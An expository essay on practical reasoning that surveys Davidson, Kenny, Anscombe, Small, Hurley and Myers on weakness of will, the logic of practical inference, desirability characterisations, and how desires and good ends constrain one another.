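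The fault, then, is irrationality, not contradiction. Davidson compares it with ignoring evidence. Rudolf Carnap and Hempel had held that a rational person believes the hypothesis supported by all her available relevant evidence. They treated this as a requirement on the person, not a rule of inductive logic. Davidson added a parallel requirement for action, the *principle of continence*, which is to perform the action judged best on the basis of all available relevant reasons. Without it, the chess player could agree that her children's weekends outweigh the tournaments, enter every tournament anyway, and violate no requirement of reason that Davidson had described.

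He also suggested a description of weakness of will that doesn't use "all things considered". An agent is incontinent if she acts for a reason *r* but judges another action better on the basis of a fuller reason that includes *r*. This version fits everyday cases well, because people rarely consider everything. The islander who breaks up his boat to mend the roof is incontinent if he has compared the boat with the roof and thinks the boat matters more.

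One objection to the solution is that Davidson's two claims rule out judging unconditionally that another available action would be better and still not doing it. A smoker lighting a cigarette may well say that it would be better not to, and not just that it would be better in light of most of his reasons. Davidson has to say that the smoker's judgement is really relative to his reasons, or that he does not quite mean it. That seems right for some smokers but rather forced for others. The objection does not affect the treatment of the candy, because one can accept that each goal supports only a relative judgement without accepting Davidson's two claims about how judgement and action are connected.

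### Kenny's logic of satisfactoriness

Davidson offers no rule for telling when a conclusion survives the addition of a further goal. In "Practical Inference" (1966), the British philosopher Anthony Kenny proposed a system that has one. Kenny thought that, just as valid theoretical arguments never lead from truths to a falsehood, rules for practical reasoning should never take us from a plan that will satisfy our desires to one that will not. On his account, a plan is satisfactory for a set of wants if, given the facts, carrying it out guarantees that every want in the set is satisfied.

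The rules of this *logic of satisfactoriness* are those of ordinary logic in reverse. "I hug Fred" entails "I hug someone", so a person who wants to hug someone may settle on hugging Fred. The man who wants vitamin X may settle on the tripe because eating it guarantees that he gets some. One advantage of the system is that it covers means that are sufficient but not necessary. Ordinary deduction from ends leads most naturally to necessary means, but hungry people eat sandwiches even when other food would do.

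In Kenny's example, a traveller wants to be in London at 4.15 (*G*) and will be there in time if he catches the 2.30 train. If *G* is his only want, catching the 2.30 is satisfactory. But if he also wants to work on the journey (*H*), the 2.30 is always too crowded, whereas the 1.45 is half empty and also arrives in time. Catching the 2.30 still guarantees *G*, but not *G* and *H* together, so he should take the 1.45.

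Suppose he has a third want, *K*, to have lunch with his sister until two o'clock. The 1.45 satisfies *G* and *H* but leaves too early for *K*. The 2.30 satisfies *G* and *K* but not *H*. If these are the only trains, neither plan satisfies all three wants. He might look for another plan, such as paying for a reserved seat on the 2.30, but he may want the money for something else.

In this system, a new want can only shorten the list of satisfactory plans, because a plan that guarantees three things also guarantees any two of them. A new fact can only lengthen it, because whatever follows from a plan and some facts still follows when more facts are added. The 2.30 still reaches London by 4.15 when it is crowded, so the crowding matters to the traveller only because he wants to work. If he learns that the 2.30 is running late, however, he learns that one of his original premises was false,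 and his case falls under question (a).

Small's objections to the tripe work in the same way. A high level of cholesterol overturns the conclusion because the man has, or ought to have, aims other than getting his vitamins. It does not stop the tripe from supplying vitamin X, and it would not worry a man who cared only about vitamins. He may never set out to achieve some of these other aims. *On the so-called Logic of Practical Inference* (2004) mentions Anselm Müller's notion of limiting ends, and allows that an agent may add to his reasoning the protective clause that nothing excludes the proposed action. The driver's wish not to block a stranger's gateway seems to be a limiting end. She did not go out in the car in order to leave gateways clear, but she will not avoid a crash in a way that blocks one.

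### Whether practical reasoning needs its own logic

Anscombe rejected Kenny's system in an essay she wrote in 1974, also called "Practical Inference". As Small reports, she thought it comical that the system leaves out inferences to means that are necessary but not sufficient. If I cannot drive to work without starting the engine, it seems reasonable to conclude that I should start it. But starting the engine does not guarantee that I get to work, so Kenny's rules do not allow the conclusion.

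Kenny can fairly answer that a necessary step is worth taking only as part of a plan that will work, and his rules do license the whole plan, including both starting the engine and opening the garage door. Small himself asks what the point of starting the engine would be if the door won't open. Brown (2024) similarly argues in *The Use of Reason* that practical inference is best understood as identifying sufficient means. If the traveller's work requires a seat he can't get, he has no reason to carry his papers to the station.

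Anscombe also objected that Kenny's rules permit arbitrary additions. If catching the 2.30 guarantees that the traveller is in London by 4.15, so does catching the 2.30 and throwing his luggage out of the window. Kenny can reply that the traveller presumably wants to keep his luggage, and that the larger plan fails once this want is included. The reply is less convincing when the addition is harmless. Catching the 2.30 and humming a tune also guarantees that the traveller is in London by 4.15, but the humming does nothing to get him there, so a plan can guarantee a goal even if parts of it don't help bring the goal about.

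Kenny came to accept at least one of Anscombe's criticisms. *On the so-called Logic of Practical Inference* quotes his later admission that the logic of satisfactoriness concerns only how states of affairs satisfy wants. He wrote that it needs a further logic for describing actions before it can apply to people who must bring those states about. Otherwise it would suit fairy godmothers and trap people like Midas, who got the gold he wished for but had not included food in the wish. The system must also require that the agent can carry out the plan. If the 2.30 does not run on Sundays, "I catch the 2.30 this Sunday" contradicts the facts. A contradiction entails everything, so by Kenny's definition the impossible plan would satisfy every want the traveller has.

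Anscombe's most important objection was that practical reasoning needs no special logic. In her example, if plants are fed with substances XYZ, they grow spectacularly, and if the substances are in the soil, the plants will be fed by them. A botanist who finds XYZ in the soil can predict spectacular growth. A gardener who wants spectacular growth can decide to put XYZ in the soil. Both use the same two conditional statements, connected in the same way, the botanist to make a prediction and the gardener to find something to do. Small compares the claim that they need different logics with the claim that the road from Thebes to Athens is a different road from the one from Athens to Thebes.

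She seems to be right about this. Kenny's rules allow a step from a goal to a plan only when ordinary logic already allows the step from the plan, given the facts, to the goal. But the difference in use still matters when we add something. Suppose XYZ also kills bees. The botanist can add this to his premises and his prediction stands. For the gardener who wants to keep her bees, a plan that leads to spectacular growth is no longer enough, because it must also keep the bees alive. Her new goal adds to what the plan must achieve, whereas the botanist's new information only adds to his premises. Ordinary logic guarantees that a conclusion survives additions to the premises, but not that premises sufficient for one conclusion are sufficient for two.

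Kenny was right that a further goal can overturn a conclusion about means. His definition of a satisfactory plan explains why, but the explanation does not require a second logic. Small agrees with Anscombe that practical reasoning is practical because of how it is used, and adds that this use also gives it a distinctive form. Anscombe was by then largely indifferent to whether it had one.

Aune also holds that ordinary logic is enough for practical reasoning, but he applies it directly to statements of intention such as "I will do *A*". He concludes that when there are several ways of reaching an end, a person normally chooses one rather than deducing which to take, and others may judge her choice reasonable or rash. Adding a premise about which means are preferable in general could turn the choice into a deduction, but Aune regards such a premise as artificial. Anscombe thought that people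 pursuing an end usually have several suitable means available and nothing in the end itself to decide between them.

### How goals are weighed

Davidson and Kenny both explain how an argument can remain good after a further goal has overturned its conclusion. The argument supports the conclusion only relative to a consideration, for Davidson, or a set of wants, for Kenny. The further goal leaves that support intact but gives the agent more to take into account.

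Kenny's test requires a plan to satisfy all three of the traveller's wants. It takes no account of how much he cares about working on the train or lunching with his sister, so it gives him no guidance when no plan satisfies all three. *Desires in Practical Reasoning* (2006) proposes a looser standard, under which a plan should satisfy at least some of the agent's important ends, be consistent with satisfying others, and conflict with as few as possible. The traveller could then choose lunch with his sister and the crowded train. But he would still have to decide which of his ends are important, and whether conflict with one important end is worse than conflict with several small ones.

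Requiring a guarantee is also too strict for most practical purposes. Brown retells Anscombe's story about an old woman in Austria under Nazi rule who was hiding Jews in her attic. When a young SS officer came to ask about them, the woman could not tell him the truth, but Anscombe said she must not lie either. The woman pretended to take him for a nephew she had not seen since he was a boy. She kissed him, asked after his mother and pressed coffee and cakes on him until he was too embarrassed to repeat his question. This let her protect the Jews without lying, though it did not guarantee that he would leave. Brown points out how hard it can be to think of such a plan in time. Even with a weaker standard than a guarantee, the woman could at best have used Kenny's rules to confirm that her plan was good enough once she had thought of it.

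Davidson's judgements are comparative, so they can rank actions when none of them achieves everything, and they can take account of risk. The traveller can judge that the 2.30 is better on the whole even though he will have to stand. But Kenny gives a test that anyone can apply, while Davidson says only that the agent's considerations support one action over another, not how much each contributes. Decision theory would put numbers on these contributions, but it derives them from preferences the agent already has. The principle of continence does not settle how much each consideration contributes either, because it requires the agent to act on her all-things-considered judgement however badly she has weighed the considerations behind it.

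Anscombe's essay leaves the weighing of goals outside logic. If the gardener can have spectacular growth or her bees but not both, she still has to decide which she wants more, even if every relevant conditional is true and every inference is valid.

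## Anscombe on practical reasoning and the practically sound agent

Logic doesn't help the gardener choose between spectacular growth and her bees, but one choice may still be better than the other. Anscombe thought that practical reasoning could go wrong even when every inference in it was valid, because the end it served might be bad. Her reasons depend on her account of what it is to want something, which she approached through a question people ask one another every day.

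### The question "Why?"

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, asks what distinguishes intentional actions from everything else that people do. She answers that they are the actions to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. (In the first edition she set out to "justify" this account. In the second, as *Anscombe’s Intentions* points out, she offered only to "clarify" it.)

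This may look circular, because we seem to need the idea of an intentional action to understand what a reason for acting is. Anscombe tries to avoid the circle by describing how people answer or refuse the question. A man who is sawing a plank can refuse the question "Why are you sawing Smith's plank?" by saying that he did not know it was Smith's. He was sawing intentionally, but he was not intentionally sawing Smith's plank. Someone who has knocked a cup off a table may say that she thought she saw a face at the window and it made her jump. She knows without investigating what caused her to knock the cup over, but she has not given a reason for doing it.

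Anscombe thinks that a person who says he was doodling "for no particular reason" has accepted the question "Why?" and answered it, just as I accept and answer the question of how much money I have in my pocket when I say "None". Her account therefore leaves room, as Davidson's does, for people to act intentionally without any further end.

Anscombe was stricter about what counts as practical reasoning. As Small notes, she denied that "He killed my father, so I shall kill him" is an example, because the speaker has a motive but has not worked out how to get anything. In practical reasoning, as she understood it in *Intention*, the agent wants something at some distance from what he is doing now, and has calculated that what he is doing will lead to it.

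### The man at the pump

In Anscombe's best-known example, a man is pumping water into the cistern of a house. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison whose effects nobody will notice until it is too late for a cure. The leaders of a great state, who are exterminating the Jews and may be planning a world war, live in the house with their families. The man who poisoned the source believes that once these leaders are dead, good men will take power and govern well, and he has explained all this to the man at the pump.

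As the man works, his arm goes up and down, his muscles contract, the pump clicks, and his arm casts an odd shadow on a rockery. All of these descriptions are true, and we can find out which of them describe what he is doing intentionally by asking him why he is doing it. He is moving his arm to work the pump, working the pump to replenish the water supply, and replenishing the water supply to poison the people in the house. He has no answer when asked why he is casting a shadow on the rockery, and may not have noticed that he is. In Anscombe's view, he is performing one action with four descriptions, from moving his arm to poisoning the household. Each description after the first takes in more of the circumstances and gives the end to which the previous one is the means.

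If we then ask why he wants to poison these people, he may say that he wants to save the Jews, or to put good men in power. The series breaks here. We can say that he is poisoning the household while he is still at the pump, but we would hesitate to say that he is already putting good men in power, because so much else has to happen first. He hopes to achieve that by what he is doing.

Thompson (1998), in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, observes that the question "Why?" brings out these descriptions in the reverse of the order in which an agent would reason from end to means. Someone planning the murders would begin with the wish to be rid of the leaders, settle on the water supply as the means, and end by working the pump. The man need not have gone through any such steps. Small stresses that Anscombe thought it absurd to take Aristotle's examples of practical reasoning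 as records of what passes through people's minds. The examples set out an order of means and ends, which the man still knows because he can say straight away what he is pumping for, without observing himself.

Suppose instead that the man has been told about the poison but does not care about it. He wants his pay and is doing his usual job. By Anscombe's test he is intentionally replenishing the water supply, but he is not intentionally replenishing it with poisoned water, because the poison is not a means to earning his wages. He is still hardly innocent. *Anscombe’s Intention*, an introduction for students from God and the Good Life, suggests that in holding people responsible we should ask whether they knew, or should have known, that a description was true of what they were doing, and this man knew. The first man could not have changed his intention by telling himself that he was only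 earning a living. Anscombe called it "obvious bosh" to think that people can determine their intentions by making such little speeches to themselves.

### Where the questions stop

If we keep asking someone what he is doing something for, the questions have to end somewhere. Anscombe thought that they properly end when he gives a *desirability characterisation*, a description that shows what he sees as good in the thing he wants. "It's pleasant" and "It will keep me healthy" are both examples.

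Anscombe rejects the view, held by many philosophers, that a person can want anything at all, with or without a desirability characterisation. She invites these philosophers to go up to someone and say, "I want a saucer of mud." The other person will probably ask what it is for. Suppose the philosopher replies that it isn't for anything and that he just wants it. A listener who takes him seriously will try to find out what is desirable about the mud. Perhaps it is a symbol of something, or he enjoys looking at it, or he wants something to call his own. If he rejects every suggestion and says that he merely happens to want it, Anscombe thinks he is talking nonsense.

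Anscombe thinks we can understand someone who wants mud if he can say what is good about having it. A potter might want some to test the clay, and an exile might want some because it came from his parents' farm. She also imagines someone who says he wants a pin but denies wanting it for anything. We give him one, he thanks us and says his want has been satisfied, and then he puts the pin down and forgets about it. It is hard to see in what sense he wanted it.

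This example causes little trouble for a Humean, since the man barely has a disposition to get or keep a pin. A harder case would be a man who spends his weekends filling saucers with mud and will not let anyone take them away. Anscombe replies that his behaviour is already beginning to make sense, because he seems to want to own them, even if this is idiotic. But a Humean can say that we would have to count him as wanting the mud whether or not we could see anything in it for him. The example shows how much we rely on desirability characterisations to understand what people want, but it does not quite prove that a desire without one is impossible.

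Davidson's man with a yen to drink a can of paint falls between these cases. If he picks up an open can and drinks from it on impulse, Anscombe can say that he did it for no particular reason. If he spends the morning buying the paint and finding something to open it with, he has calculated how to get what he wants, and she would expect him to be able to say something in favour of getting it. He might say that he has always wondered what it would taste like, or that he wants the craving to stop. Either answer would be enough, even if he also thinks that drinking the paint is not worth it.

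The series of "What for?" questions can also end in a dreadful aim. Anscombe deliberately chose an example that her readers would not morally approve of, so that their approval would play no part. Some Nazis are trapped near a compound full of Jewish children and are certain to die. One of the Nazis begins to set up a mortar. He chooses the site because it has the features a mortar needs, and he uses a mortar because it is the best way to kill the children. Asked why he wants to kill them, he says that it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour exterminating Jews. There is then no further "What for?" to ask. We can dispute that it befits anyone, or ask how he could ever have become a Nazi, but we would then be attacking what he values, not asking what else he hopes to gain.

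### Good as the object of wanting

Anscombe argues that good is the object of wanting as truth is the object of judgement. To judge that it is raining is to take that to be true, and to want something, in the sense that concerns her, is to see it "under the aspect of some good". She adds that not everything people judge is true and not everything they want is good. The Nazi sees killing the children as fitting, which is enough to make his want intelligible, though what he wants is evil.

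Anscombe herself points out limits to the comparison. We call a judgement true because of how it relates to the facts, but we call things good in their own right, and call a desire good only because its object is. One has a true idea of a kettle, whereas one wants a good kettle. Moreover, someone who wants a thing must think it good in some way, but it need not really be good. A man who swallows a quack remedy for his heart is wrong to think that it will do him good. But Anscombe adds that the good he has in mind must really be one of the many forms of good, as health is. If he said the remedy attracted him because its name had an odd number of letters, his desire would be as unintelligible as the desire for a saucer of mud.

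Anscombe insists that good has many forms, so she can make sense even of Satan's "Evil, be thou my good" in Milton's *Paradise Lost*. If Satan says that the good of a thing is that it is bad, we can ask what is good about its being bad. He might answer that goodness is slavish and inglorious, and that by rejecting it he keeps his will free. We can understand this answer because freedom is a recognisable good.

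David Velleman objected in "The Guise of the Good" (1992) that this turns Satan into a rather sappy figure who still loves the good at heart. He thought a person in despair could do things precisely because he saw them as bad. Anscombe could reply that such a person must still see some point in what he does, such as spite or a kind of honesty about his situation. This seems plausible for many cases of despair. But the more readily we accept any point as a form of good, the less we say about a desire by saying that it aims at the good.

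On Anscombe's account, a critic of someone's goals can ask whether what that person wants really is good in the respect he has in mind. But to want something, a person only has to see *some* good in it. He need not think that it is good on the whole, or that it fits with the other good things he could pursue.

### Valid reasoning in the service of a bad end

An argument's validity is distinct from the truth of its premises. "All fish are mammals, and a trout is a fish, so a trout is a mammal" is a valid argument with a false premise. In her 1974 essay "Practical Inference", Anscombe drew a similar distinction for practical reasoning. Small reports that she thought practical reasoning needs a good end in the way that a theoretical argument needs true premises. As Small defines the terms, practical reasoning is *valid* if the action it leads to would be good, supposing its end were good and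 its premises true. It is *sound* if it is valid, its end is good, and its premises are true.

By these definitions, the Nazi's reasoning about the mortar can be valid, since the site is suitable and the mortar will do what he wants. His reasoning is unsound because his end is bad. If he had set up the mortar where it could not reach the compound, another Nazi could have pointed out the mistake, and correcting it would have made matters worse.

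The definitions treat the end separately from the premises, and Anscombe had a reason for this. In one of her examples, a farmer who wants a Jersey cow hears that there are good ones in the Hereford market and decides to go there. As Small explains, Anscombe thought that "I want a Jersey cow" should not be one of the farmer's premises. He reasons from a fact about the market, and his want makes that fact a reason to go. Someone who hoped to ruin the farm might take the same fact as a reason to stay away.

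A fact about what one wants can be a premise, but it then plays a different part from the desire that motivates the reasoning. Anscombe, who credits the example to Anselm Müller, imagines someone who goes to see a psychiatrist because she wants to kill her parents. Small points out that this want is among the facts she reasons from. Her desire to be rid of the trouble moves her to make the appointment. Unlike the farmer, who simply pursues what he wants, she treats one of her desires as something to deal with for the sake of another. The example shows that an agent can reason about her own desires.

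Small raises a difficulty about the parallel between goodness and truth. If a theoretical argument is sound, its conclusion is true. But the man who eats the tripe for its vitamin X has a good end and true premises, yet he ought to leave the dish alone if it is meant for someone else. By the definition just given, his reasoning would then be invalid, although nobody can find a mistake in it.

One way out is to weaken the definition of validity, so that practical reasoning is valid if the action really is a way of achieving the end, given the premises. This is close to Anscombe's later view that the gardener and the botanist rely on the same conditional statements about XYZ. The man's reasoning about the tripe is then valid after all. But on this definition, valid reasoning from true premises to a good end does not always lead to a good action. If soundness required nothing more, reasoning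 that led someone to eat another person's dinner could be sound, so soundness must also depend on something besides the end the agent started from.

### What makes practical inference practical

Small reports that Müller developed Anscombe's later idea that practical reasoning is practical because of how people use it. Müller held that practical reasoning, like the action it leads to, is done for the sake of an end. A farmer who wants a cow thinks about markets in order to get one, knowing that this thinking will help him. On this view the purpose belongs to the reasoning itself, and is not something the farmer adds afterwards.

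The purpose of practical reasoning also limits what it can be about. A historian can conclude that Hume died in 1776, but nobody can now make it his end that Hume should have died then. Anscombe saw this and restricted the ends of practical reasoning to future matters that our actions can affect. Müller thought the purpose affected the inferences too, and warned against treating practical reasoning as simply a mirror image of theoretical reasoning. In a passage that Small uses as the epigraph to his essay, Müller wrote that a full account of practical soundness should draw on the purpose that practical reason has by its nature.

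Small argues that the use of practical reasoning changes its form more than Anscombe realised. Suppose nobody can work the pump in her example without making it click. Anyone who fills the cistern by pumping must then make the pump click, but it would be absurd for him to reason, "I want to fill the cistern, so I shall make the pump click." The clicking necessarily accompanies the pumping but does nothing to fill the cistern. We cannot distinguish how pumping relates to the clicking from how it relates to the filling by logic alone, since "if he pumps, it clicks" and "if he pumps, the cistern fills" have the same form.

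For this reason Small suggests that the thought connecting means and end in practical reasoning is not an ordinary conditional. A doctor could use "If I drink no alcohol, I won't have a hangover" to predict how I will feel tomorrow, but someone deciding what to do thinks of drinking no alcohol as *a way* of avoiding a hangover. In Small's view, being a way of doing something is the practical form of the "if… then" itself, not a further fact about not drinking, such as its being cheap or dull. If he is right, Anscombe was a little too quick to write that it was a matter of indifference whether we say there are two kinds of inference.

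Neither Müller's view nor Small's, taken as an account of how means lead to ends, rules out the Nazi's reasoning. He too reasons for the sake of an end and thinks of the mortar as a way of achieving it. To say what is wrong with his reasoning as a whole, we need an account of good ends. In her writings on practical reasoning, Anscombe comes closest to giving one when she discusses Aristotle.

### Practical truth

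In *Practical Truth* (1993), Anscombe discusses a passage of the *Nicomachean Ethics* in which Aristotle says that the business of practical thinking is "truth in agreement with right desire". He held that a decision is sound only if the agent's reasons are true, the agent's will is right, and the will pursues the same things that are named in those reasons.

Anscombe again starts from the many descriptions of a single action. Someone writes his name on a piece of paper. He is signing a contract to sell his car so that the bailiffs cannot take it to pay a fine, which he does not want to pay because he thinks it unjust. Any of these descriptions could be false. For example, if the paper is not a valid contract, he is not selling the car, and if the fine is fair, he is not resisting an injustice. His decision is sound only if every description under which he chooses the action is true of what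 he does.

In Anscombe's reading of Aristotle, the last of these descriptions is always "doing well". Everyone who decides what to do, whether he is good or bad, believes that he is doing well in acting as he does. A man who signs a petition for the torture of prisoners, because he promised some conspirators that he would, may be right that he is signing his name, keeping a promise and staying out of trouble, but he is wrong that he is doing well. *Practical truth* is truth that someone brings about by acting on a sound decision, and it includes the truth of the description "doing well". If an agent wrongly believes that his chosen action is a case of doing well, the result is practical falsehood.

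A falling branch that breaks a teapot brings about a truth, as *Practical Truth* admits, because it makes it true that the teapot is broken. But nothing of interest follows from this, since the branch had no view about what it was doing. In an earlier and more helpful example of Anscombe's, a shopper goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. Thompson explains that if list and basket do not match, the detective has to correct his list, whereas the shopper has to change what is in his basket. A person who decides to do well is in the shopper's position. If what he does turns out not to be doing well, the fault lies in his choice.

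Anscombe uses Aristotle's conditions to distinguish the wicked man from the weak-willed one. The weak-willed man may have a true idea of what doing well would be but fail to pursue it, while the wicked man pursues what he falsely believes to be doing well. The wicked man may have gone wrong at an earlier step. Helping your neighbours is doing well, Anscombe remarks, "but killing someone for them is not helping them." A man who kills for his neighbours may have started from a good end, and may be right that his victim was making their lives a misery, but he is wrong to count the killing as help.

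The same essay criticises what Anscombe calls the monolithic conception of desire, the assumption that we can tell what a person wants from what he does. People can want not to get something they want, as the woman who visits the psychiatrist does. Someone who chooses a means also wants the end she chooses it for, even if she never decided to adopt that end. The chess player may never have decided to care about her children, but when she stays at home on a Saturday for their sake, wanting their happiness is part of her decision.

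### Hurley's practically sound agent

Hurley, in *Davidson’s Debt to Anscombe*, combines these ideas into a picture of the practically sound agent. Such an agent wants ends that are in fact good, and wants them for the reasons that make them good. In doing so, she takes account of how good ends limit one another and which means are permissible for which ends. Hurley uses this picture to explain why Davidson thought that desires depend on one another.

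*(Anscombe on) Absolute Prohibitions* (2019) illustrates bad practical reasoning with a fable by La Fontaine, borrowed from the French philosopher Vincent Descombes. A bear keeps flies off his friend, an old gardener, while the gardener sleeps. When a fly settles on the old man's nose, the bear throws a paving stone at it and kills both the fly and his friend. If the bear's only end had been to stop the fly, his reasoning would have been impeccable. But he wanted to stop it so that his friend could sleep, and killing his friend defeated that end. The bear can see his mistake without considering any other end he has.

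Now suppose the bear has more sense. He notices that the flies come to feed on the plums that fall from a tree next to the old man's bench, and he is strong enough to pull up the tree. If he does, the flies will go and his friend will sleep undisturbed. The end is good, the premises are true, and pulling up the tree would achieve the end. But the old man has looked after the tree for thirty years, and the bear also wants him to go on enjoying his garden. This second end rules out pulling up the tree. The bear should rake up the plums or move the bench instead.

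This is an example of question (b), where a sub-goal conflicts with another of the agent's ends. The bear has no reason to care less about his friend's sleep; he only has to give up one way of securing it. If soundness required only a good end, true premises and a means that works, his plan to pull up the tree would be sound. Hurley's agent would reject the plan because she considers how each of her ends bears on the others. This also deals with the difficulty about the tripe, since the man who wants his vitamins presumably also wants not to eat other people's dinners.

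Anscombe plainly states that a practically sound agent's ends must in fact be good. She also comes close to saying that the agent must want them for the right reasons, since she follows Aristotle in requiring that thought and desire agree and that the descriptions under which someone chooses an action be true of it. Suppose a man does a good thing by visiting his sick uncle, but goes because he believes the visits will get him into the will. If he is wrong about the will, one of the descriptions under which he chose the visit is false. If he is right, that description is true, but he still does not want the visits for what makes them good. To exclude this second case as well, we have to say more than Anscombe does, though probably nothing she would have rejected.

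The claim that good ends limit one another is mostly Hurley's inference. He supports it with the phrase "sound practical thinking" from "Practical Truth", which he cites to page 73 of the 1999 reprint. Anscombe uses the phrase in passing, to say that Aristotle does not write as if he had to consider only sound practical thinking. In the essay she mentions sound decisions and "the sound man", but not a practically sound agent, and she does not discuss how one good end restricts the pursuit of another.

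Still, the inference is natural. If every decision aims at doing well, and a person who secures one good by wrecking a more important one has not done well, then a sound decision must take both goods into account. Anscombe's remarks about avoiding a car crash also suggest she assumed that people pursue each end within limits set by their other ends.

Hurley then goes further, writing that to see what one wants as good is to take its pursuit to be consistent with the other relevant good ends. This may be true of the sound agent, but Anscombe does not say it of everyone who wants something. She requires only that her Nazi see something fitting in what he is about to do, not that he believe it is consistent with any other good. The bear who wants to pull up the tree can likewise see the good of a quiet afternoon for his friend without thinking of the plums at all. If every desire carried the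 commitment Hurley describes, wanting something without considering one's other ends would be a mistake about what is good, whereas for Anscombe it could simply be a desire for one good thing among many.

The reference to permissible means has a firmer basis in Anscombe's work, but it comes largely from her ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* explains that she distinguished choosing to kill the innocent as a means to one's end from choosing to do something else that one knows will kill them. She held that the first is always murder, while the second may or may not be. Bombing a city to make its government surrender is an example of the first. Giving a dying patient a drug for terrible pain, knowing that it will shorten his life, is an example of the second and need not be murder. The distinction relies on *Intention*, because we find out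 whether a death is someone's means by asking what he is doing and what for.

In *Intention*, Anscombe insisted that moral approval is irrelevant to the logic of practical reasoning, so one might hesitate to combine the book with her ethics as Hurley does. Recent work on Anscombe gives him some support. Wiseman argues that the book grew out of Anscombe's ethical and political disputes between 1956 and 1958, including her public opposition to Oxford's honorary degree for President Truman. Imperial (2025), in *Rething Metaethics with G.E.M. Anscombe*, similarly maintains that she revived the philosophy of action to re-establish practical philosophy, and bases an approach to metaethics on her point that one action has many descriptions. This work suggests that Anscombe separated validity from morality so that she could say more clearly what is wrong with valid reasoning that ends in murder.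 It does not show that validity depends on morality, a view the Nazi example was meant to refute.

The role of permissible means also makes it harder to treat practical soundness as a relation among an agent's own desires. Suppose the flies come from a neighbour's dungheap, and the bear could get rid of them by killing the neighbour. If he is fond of the neighbour, one of his other ends rules this out, just as his concern for the garden ruled out pulling up the tree. But suppose he doesn't care about the neighbour, or about anything else that would count against killing him. His desires then fit together, and they all support the killing. Anscombe would still say that he is not helping his friend and not doing well. The good he overlooks is a reason for him to want something he does not yet want, and he could not find that reason by examining his existing desires.

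## Hurley, Myers and Ludwig on why desires depend on one another

The bear who does not care about his neighbour has no desire that counts against killing him. A critic might still be able to show him his mistake by appealing to something he does want, but that depends on what a desire is. If wanting his friend to sleep consists partly in taking that sleep to be good, the critic can ask the bear what is good about it and whether the neighbour's life is good in the same way. If wanting is only a readiness to act, she can do little more than tell him what is likely to happen.

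In 2020 the journal *Dialogue* published a symposium on the book by Myers and Verheggen, in which Hurley, Ludwig and Myers disagreed about why desires depend on one another. All three think Davidson accepted the Humean theory of motivation, on which nobody acts without a desire. Hurley holds that every desire normally contains a judgement that its object is desirable. Myers holds that desires are separate from such judgements but, taken together, tend to follow them. Ludwig thinks that desires depend on one another only in the ways that decision theory describes. Each offers his view both as a reading of Davidson and as a defensible account of desire, and he could be right about one and wrong about the other.

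### A puzzle about value judgements

Suppose a smoker says sincerely that it would be good to stop. Davidson thought that her judgement could be objectively true or false. He also accepted *internalism*, the view that someone who makes such a judgement has some motive to act on it. These claims are hard to combine with the Humean account of pro-attitudes. If the smoker's remark expresses a disposition to stop, that explains why it would move her, but not how it could be true. If it expresses a belief, it can be true, but according to the Humean theory of motivation no belief could move her by itself.

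Myers had approached the same problem in "Desires and Normative Truths" (2012). In the summary on his York University page, he says that there can be truths about what people have reason to do only if the states that motivate people can be correct or incorrect, but that dispositions to pursue an object seem to be neither. He concludes that we should keep both this requirement and the Humean theory of motivation, and give up the Humean account of pro-attitudes. Hurley agrees, but would replace the Humean account with something different from what Myers proposes.

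### Hurley: a judgement in every desire

According to Hurley, a desire has two parts. Someone who wants to improve the taste of a stew is disposed to do what she thinks will improve it, and she also has an *evaluative commitment*: she takes the improvement to be desirable. This commitment can be mistaken, so there can be objective truth about what is desirable. Anyone who sincerely calls the improvement desirable also has some motive to bring it about, because the disposition comes with the commitment.

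Hurley sees nothing strange in a state that has both parts, because Davidson thought of beliefs in the same way. Someone who believes it is raining takes this to be true and is also disposed to draw conclusions from it, remember it when it matters and act accordingly. Hurley had already defended this reading in *A Davidsonian Reconciliation of Internalism, Objectivity, and the Belief-desire Theory* (2002), where he argued that asserting a value judgement is conceptually connected to both a desire and a belief about what is valuable. He returned to it in *Desire, Judgment, and Reason* (2007).

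Hurley's argument that desires depend on one another starts from how people defend their commitments. If someone asks the chess player what is desirable about winning club games, she can answer that trying to beat strong players develops her skills, and that developing them is good. She defends the desirability of winning by citing the desirability of skill. Hurley infers that the content of her desire to win depends on the content of her desire for skill. He adds that good evidence against the desirability of winning, drawn from other desirable ends, would extinguish her desire to win, just as good evidence against a belief extinguishes the belief.

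This inference from a desire's justification to its content is rather quick. A second player might want to win the same games for the honour of the club. She would justify her desire differently, but it is not obvious that she wants something different. Hurley could reply that the same results would not always satisfy both players. If an opponent falls ill and forfeits the game, the second player has what she wanted, while the player who wants skill has gained nothing. The reply works for this pair, but in other pairs the two people will have different reasons and still be satisfied by exactly the same results.

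People also go on wanting things after accepting the arguments against them. A smoker may agree with everything her doctor says and want a cigarette as much as before. Hurley allows for such cases by saying that desires contain evaluative commitments *ceteris paribus* (other things being equal). But this makes the comparison with belief less exact. If someone agreed that all the evidence was against rain and still expected it, we would suspect that she had not understood the evidence, whereas we would not suspect the smoker of misunderstanding her doctor.

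The kind of defence Hurley describes also most naturally justifies a sub-goal by the end it serves. A player who wants skill for its own sake has no further end to cite. She may have other desirable ends, and Hurley speaks generally of justifying ends by inference from "other ends", but he does not explain how that inference would work when she does not want the skill for the sake of any of them. His argument therefore best supports dependence between desires in cases where a Humean would already expect it.

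### Myers: desires that follow beliefs about reasons

Myers thinks that Hurley ties desires too closely to judgements. On his account, a person can believe that she has reason to do something without wanting to do it, and she can want to do something without believing that she has any reason to. The connection between desires and normative beliefs holds across her desires as a whole, which "aim, as a system," to get matters of reason right, even if one of them does not respond to the others.

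Hurley calls the two positions individual and systemic. On the individual view, each desire involves taking its object to be good. On the systemic view, a person can have an odd craving for something she doesn't take to be good, and the craving can still belong to a set of desires that mostly changes when her beliefs about her reasons change. Myers takes the systemic idea from Michael Smith, who thinks that people's desires typically adjust to their beliefs about their reasons. Myers compares it with T. M. Scanlon's claim that the attitudes that move us are typically sensitive to our judgements.

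Hurley objects that Scanlon is a poor guide to Davidson. In Scanlon's view, a rational person who believes she has a conclusive reason to do something will generally do it for that reason, without needing a separate desire. Hurley thinks this view rejects the Humean theory of motivation, which Davidson accepted. Myers is less sure that Scanlon rejects it. In any case, Myers can adopt Scanlon's idea that desires are sensitive to judgements about reasons without adopting his account of what moves people to act.

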